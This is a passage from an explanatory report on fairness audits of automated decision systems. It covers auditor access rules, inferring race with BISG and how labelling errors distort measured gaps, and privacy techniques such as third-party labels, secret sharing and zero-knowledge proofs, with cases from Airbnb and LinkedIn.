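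Auditors might misuse their access by trying many metrics and publishing the worst result. Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers could quickly check the claim, and that civil society groups would not want to damage their reputations. The point about reputation is optimistic, since an exaggerated accusation can also bring a group attention. Other researchers can check the claim quickly only if they can see the same data. Under the DSA, a coordinator approves access for one project at a time, so a sceptic might wait months to repeat the analysis. Stating the metric in advance would be an easier safeguard.

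Someone given access might also leak or sell people's records, and excluding journalists would not remove that danger. ProPublica published defendants' names and dates of birth, but Aleksandr Kogan, who passed Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica, worked at a university. An applicant's security measures are a better guide to this risk than their profession.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. Outside auditors may lack the money and expertise to audit difficult systems, and the research group AI Now has warned that relying on them shifts responsibility from companies to the people who suffer the harm. Hartmann and colleagues accept this, call for public funding and say outside audits should add to regulators' work. Companies would also have costs, because a compulsory testing interface could let people use a paid product for free. Limiting the number of queries would reduce that problem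 and make the model harder to copy.

A company may also invite a sympathetic auditor and turn away a critical one. The recruitment firm pymetrics let researchers examine its screening software, and critics argued that the company's funding had narrowed the audit's scope. Having a regulator vet auditors takes this choice away from the company, but strict security standards favour wealthy universities over small campaign groups. This supports the proposal for basic access without accreditation.

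For recruitment, that basic access is the easiest part of the proposal to defend, because auditors can use invented CVs and there is little reason under privacy law to refuse. Tests with invented CVs would not show what happened to the employer's actual applicants. The DUO audit is a better model for that, except that a regulator, not the organisation under audit, would decide when the statistical office receives the records.

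Legislators have so far adopted little of this. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave researchers and campaign groups no right of access to high-risk systems. The DSA's delegated act could not simply admit journalists either, because the DSA itself requires vetted researchers to belong to a research institution. A campaign group qualifies only if research is its primary goal.

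## Can bias be measured without revealing who belongs to which group?

Statistics Netherlands could help audit DUO because it already had data on where students and their parents were born. Few employers or banks can get help from such an organisation. American companies and regulators often guess people's race from their names and addresses instead. Auditors can also have a separate organisation hold the group labels, or calculate with encrypted data so that nobody sees the labels. Cryptography can protect the model too, by letting a company prove that the model passes a fairness test without showing how it works.

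### Guessing race from surname and address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses two sets of census figures: the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the share of each racial group that lives in each area. Bayes's rule combines them:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of this product over all groups

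Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A postcode is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 10,000 white people. Multiplying the surname and postcode figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for Black people and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for white people. Dividing the first result by the sum of the two, 0.00018, gives a 67% chance that someone with this surname and postcode is Black.

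The formula treats surname and address as unrelated within each racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this is often untrue, for instance because relatives who share a surname live near each other.

BISG is cheap because it doesn't require asking people anything, and it is in regular use. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, which led to a $98 million settlement. Draft rules in Colorado and guidance in New York envisage using similar estimates to test insurers. But BISG still reveals each person's probable race to the auditor.

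### How wrong guesses change the gap

Take two groups of 1,000 applicants. A lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 points. The auditor's labels are correct for 80% of people in each group, whether or not they got a loan. Of the 1,000 people labelled A, 800 really belong to A and 200 to B, and the reverse is true of those labelled B:

- Approval rate for people labelled A: (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 56%
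- Approval rate for people labelled B: (0.8 × 40%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 44%

The measured gap is 12 points, while the true gap is 20. With two equal groups, errors of this kind multiply the gap by (2 × accuracy − 1), which is 0.6 here. An auditor who knew the accuracy could divide 12 by 0.6 to recover the true gap.

The problem is worse when one group is much smaller than the other. With 900 people in group A, 100 in group B and labels that are 90% correct, the auditor labels 180 people as B, but half of them belong to A. The measured gap falls to just under 10 points. Xin and colleagues show that the same mixing occurs in the regressions that American regulators use to test for discrimination, so high overall accuracy does not guarantee a reliable audit.

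Errors can also inflate a gap if they are related to the outcome. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give an extreme example in which a lender looks only at income:

| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B | Loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 | 30 | All |
| Low-income | 30 | 70 | None |

The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. If an auditor labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood as B, the measured rates are 100% and 0%. The gap grows to 100 points because the members of B who got loans are exactly the ones the auditor mislabels as A.

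The auditor can avoid this by counting each person partly in each group. Everyone in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, which gives the correct gap of 40 points. This works here because neighbours have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. In real mortgage data, where that need not be true, Chen and colleagues found that fractional counting tended to understate the gap. Assigning each person to one group generally overstated it, by an amount that depended strongly on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning a label. Imana and colleagues report that Meta assigns someone a race when BISG gives that race a probability above 50%. Meta's figures for housing adverts may therefore have a similar error.

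Comparisons with people's real race show that these problems also occur in practice. *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15.1% for BISG among Florida voters, and a study of small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43%. BISG often mislabels minority residents of affluent areas as white. Xin and colleagues matched North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, to car insurance premiums in their postcodes. Using guessed race instead made some disparities look smaller than they were and others larger. In health records, *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) found that guessing patients' race from names and addresses did not solve the problem of missing race data.

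An auditor who finds a gap of 12 points with guessed labels therefore can't assume that the real gap is at least that large.

### How much a proxy can establish

Instead of a single estimate, an auditor can calculate every gap that is consistent with the data. Suppose 100 people from one neighbourhood apply for a loan, and the census indicates that 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B. The lender approves 60 of them, but the auditor doesn't know which group those 60 belong to. These are the two extremes:

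| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in B gets a loan | 60 of 70 (86%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 86 points |
| Everybody in B gets a loan | 30 of 70 (43%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | −57 points |

The general rule for each set of people with the same proxies is:

max(0, P(group) + P(approved) − 1) ≤ P(group and approved) ≤ min(P(group), P(approved))

Kallus and colleagues proved that the data alone cannot narrow this range of possible gaps any further. Adding more applicants would not help, because the auditor still wouldn't know how many approved applicants belong to each group. The range shrinks if the proxies predict either the group or the decision very well. If everyone in a neighbourhood belongs to group A, for example, the auditor knows the group of every applicant who lives there.

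The auditor can also get a single answer by assuming that people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval regardless of race. But that assumption excludes some of the discrimination the audit is meant to find, such as a loan officer treating two neighbours with the same surname differently because of their race.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 American mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. They used county and income as proxies for race because the public data contained no surnames. Every range included the true gap, but the ranges were wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. Surnames would probably have narrowed them. In a second test, on doses of a blood-thinning drug, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges were narrow.

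This makes the bounds a useful check on audits like the one in the Ally case. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the lender can't blame the result on wrong guesses about race. If the range includes zero, the regulator needs better data or has to defend an extra assumption.

### Is a guessed ethnicity special category data?

In the EU, a guess about someone's sensitive trait probably counts as sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, at least when the auditor attaches it to an identifiable person. The Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that Article 9 covers data that disclose something sensitive indirectly. The chance that the guess is wrong probably isn't enough to exempt it, since a reader who inferred from the Lithuanian declarations in that case that a man was gay could also have been wrong.

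A probability alone is a harder case, since a 55% chance of belonging to a minority reveals little about a person. But an auditor who calculates it to compare ethnic groups would have trouble arguing that Article 9 was irrelevant. Deleting the figure straight afterwards would reduce the risk of a leak but would not make that argument any easier.

European auditors would also struggle to guess people's groups accurately. The United States has one official set of racial categories, and its census publishes the surname tables that BISG needs. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Europe the groups that matter differ between countries and may depend on migration status, religion, Roma descent or African descent.

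### Letting a third party hold the labels

In *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, Veale and Binns (2017) proposed ways to reduce discrimination without companies having to collect sensitive data themselves. According to a summary by Privacy International, one was for trusted third parties to store the data needed to detect discrimination.

Such a third party would do for an employer what Statistics Netherlands did for DUO. The employer never learns anyone's ethnicity, but the third party may learn both an applicant's ethnicity and the decision, so applicants have to trust it to keep this data safe.

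Airbnb, the accommodation website, has used a version of this in the United States since 2020. Its Project Lighthouse measures whether guests of different races are equally successful at booking a stay. Airbnb studies perceived race, meaning the race that other people would assume from a guest's name and photograph, because that is what a prejudiced host reacts to. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe the procedure:

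1. Airbnb counts how many of each guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected. It then makes the records k-anonymous, so that each guest's counts match those of several others.
2. It sends guests' first names and photographs to an outside research partner, under a confidentiality agreement. Airbnb encrypts the file so that only the partner can read it.
3. The partner assigns a perceived race to each pair of name and photograph.
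4. Before Airbnb stores the results, the system alters some of the labels so that every set of matching records contains several races.
5. Airbnb compares acceptance rates using these altered records.

The fourth step is necessary because matching records would be no protection if all the matching guests had the same race.

All this makes it harder to detect a change in the gap. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, the smallest detectable change was up to 20% larger. Airbnb would need about 44% more data to make up for the worst case, because the required sample size grows with the square of the precision (1.2² = 1.44).

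The first results came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, Fortune's *airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares them with later ones:

| Perceived race | Successful bookings, 2021 | Successful bookings, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
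| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

The gap in booking success rates between Black and white guests fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023. The relative difference in failure rates shrank less. Black guests were 46% more likely than white guests to have a booking fail in 2021, and 37% more likely in 2023.

Airbnb attributes the change partly to its own measures, such as letting more guests book instantly, without the host's approval, and making pending requests more prominent so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Its report doesn't separate the effect of these measures from other causes.

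Lighthouse is good evidence that a company can measure racial disparities on a live platform without attaching a race to each customer's account. It is less useful as a check on Airbnb, because Airbnb chooses what to measure and publish. It also does not prevent Airbnb's staff from guessing a guest's race from a photograph. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this, and aim instead to stop anyone from targeting large numbers of guests by race.

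### Computing on split data

Auditors can use cryptography so that no single organisation needs to know the labels. In a technique called secret sharing, each applicant's device splits the answer to "Do you belong to the minority?" into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations.

The example below uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. A "yes" is 1 and a "no" is 0. The first applicant's device picks 7 at random, then sets the other share to 5, because 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves the remainder of 1 that stands for "yes".

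| Applicant | Answer | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Total, modulo 11 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

The 7 on Server 1 doesn't reveal the applicant's group, since a second share of 5 would make the answer 1 and a second share of 4 would make it 0. But each server can add up its own column. The two totals, 9 and 4, add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. This shows that two applicants belong to the minority, but not which two.

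The same method gives a selection rate. If the employer shortlisted the first and second applicants, server 1 adds 7 and 4 to get 0, and server 2 adds 5 and 7 to get 1. These results add up to 1, so the employer shortlisted one of the two minority applicants. Real systems use a much larger modulus and should not publish totals for groups this small.

The applicants have to trust the servers' owners not to pool their shares, because the combined shares would reveal every answer. An employer and a regulator would be sensible owners, since they have little reason to collude. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed this division in *Blind Justice* (2018) and showed how the two could check a model for bias, or train a fairer one, without either seeing anyone's sensitive data.

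LinkedIn now uses a related method on live systems. Two of its teams take part. The responsible AI team estimates members' race, and the product team has the results of the model under test. Osoba and colleagues, who developed the system there, describe how the teams combine their data:

1. The responsible AI team calculates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial groups. It uses BISG, along with the answers of members who stated their race in a survey. It first changes about 5% of those answers at random, a form of differential privacy.
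2. Each team encrypts the member numbers with its own key. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so the teams can match their records without seeing whose they are.
3. The product team encrypts the model's results in a way that allows arithmetic on them. The responsible AI team multiplies each encrypted result by the race probabilities and adds them up.
4. The product team decrypts only the final figures for each group.

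The product team never sees anyone's race, and individual results are never shown to the responsible AI team. The software deletes the keys and the individual records afterwards.

The encrypted calculation seems reliable. In a test on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers, it was never off by more than 0.0003. The main drawback was that testing and debugging took at least ten times as much effort as for ordinary software.

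LinkedIn has published results for two ranking systems. In the system that ranks members, LinkedIn compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant bias in the top six places. In the system that recommends items to members, it found no significant difference in quality between six racial groups.

These results are only weak evidence that the systems are fair. When surname and postcode are poor predictors of a member's race, that member counts almost equally towards every group, which pulls the measured gap towards zero. LinkedIn's test also counts a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, so it can miss differences that a direct comparison would find significant. The intervals don't include the uncertainty in the guesses about race.

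LinkedIn also had to exclude residents of some US states because of local privacy laws, as well as all members outside the US. In the recommendation test, every group's score was below 80% of the average for the full test data, probably because the members who remained after these exclusions were not typical.

Outsiders also have to place a lot of trust in LinkedIn. Both teams work for the company, which still has every member's surname and postcode and could repeat the guesses at any time. The encryption protects members better against a careless or curious employee than against a decision by the company.

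### Proving that a secret model is fair

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a bias audit, the hidden information is usually the model, so the technique helps mainly with trade secrecy, not with the privacy of the people the model assesses.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights and a random number. Nobody can read the weights from the code, and the company can't later pretend that it was computed from a different model. The company then runs the model on a test dataset and produces a proof that, for example, the selection rates of two groups differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Anyone can check this proof with a computer. If the company had cheated in the calculation, the check would almost certainly fail.

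The difficulty is speed, because proving a calculation takes far longer than doing it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, collect some timings:

| System | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | 130 parameters | Several minutes |
| Franzese and colleagues | 62,000 parameters | About 4 days (estimate) |
| FairZK | 47 million parameters | Under 6 minutes |

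Large language models are still much harder to audit this way. One system needs 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Franzese and colleagues reduced the number of predictions a fairness test must prove from a million to 7,600, but at 15 minutes each, those proofs would still take 79 days.

FairZK is fast because it calculates an upper limit on the gap without running the model on anyone's data. It uses the model's weights and a few population statistics: how far each variable's average differs between the groups, and how widely individual values spread around those averages. In a simple model that adds up weighted variables, for instance, education can widen the gap in average scores only if the model gives it weight and the groups' average education differs. The statistics can come from a census, so the company needs no individual records.

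FairZK proves an upper limit on the gap rather than the gap itself, so a fair model could get a poor score if the limit is loose. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the limits closely tracked the real gaps. They tested FairZK on research datasets, not on a system that was making decisions about people.

A valid proof can still mislead if the test data are unrepresentative. Suppose a model shortlists 10% of applicants with vocational education and 40% of the rest. In the company's test data, 20% of each group has vocational education, so both groups have a selection rate of 34% and the company can prove a gap of zero. Among real applicants, 20% of the majority but 60% of the minority have vocational education. The minority's selection rate is (0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 40%) = 22%, a gap of 12 percentage points. FairZK has the same weakness if the census averages don't describe the people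 who apply.

The company might also prove that one model is fair and then use another. To rule this out, it would have to prove for each decision that the committed model produced it. Zhang and colleagues envisage this step but focus on the fairness proof. Even with both proofs, a recruiter could ignore the model's ranking.

An auditor may also want to know about the training data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Kang et al., 2024) describes how a company can prove that it trained a committed model on a committed dataset, then answer questions about either one with further proofs. For example, it could prove how many training records came from women without releasing any of the records.

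### Collecting the labels in the first place

Encryption can protect records of people's ethnicity, but someone has to create those records first. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) lists six freely available toolkits for testing fairness, including ones from Microsoft, IBM and Google, and notes that all of them need demographic data, which practitioners often find extremely difficult to obtain.

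In the EU, anyone who asks applicants for their ethnicity needs an Article 9 exception, even if software encrypts the answers immediately. Secret sharing could still make it easier to rely on consent, because applicants would feel less pressure to agree if the employer could not see what they answered or whether they had answered.

An employer that relies on Article 4a could cite encryption as part of the state-of-the-art security the article requires. It is less clear whether the employer could send shares to a second server, since the article forbids giving other parties access to the data. The server's owner can learn nothing from a single share, so there is a good argument that sending it does not give access, but no court has considered that argument.

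Even a lawful and secure survey leaves out the people who don't answer. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race. LinkedIn tried to correct statistically for the difference between these members and the rest, but the corrected figures were reliable only in direction, not in size, so LinkedIn guesses the race of the members who haven't stated it.
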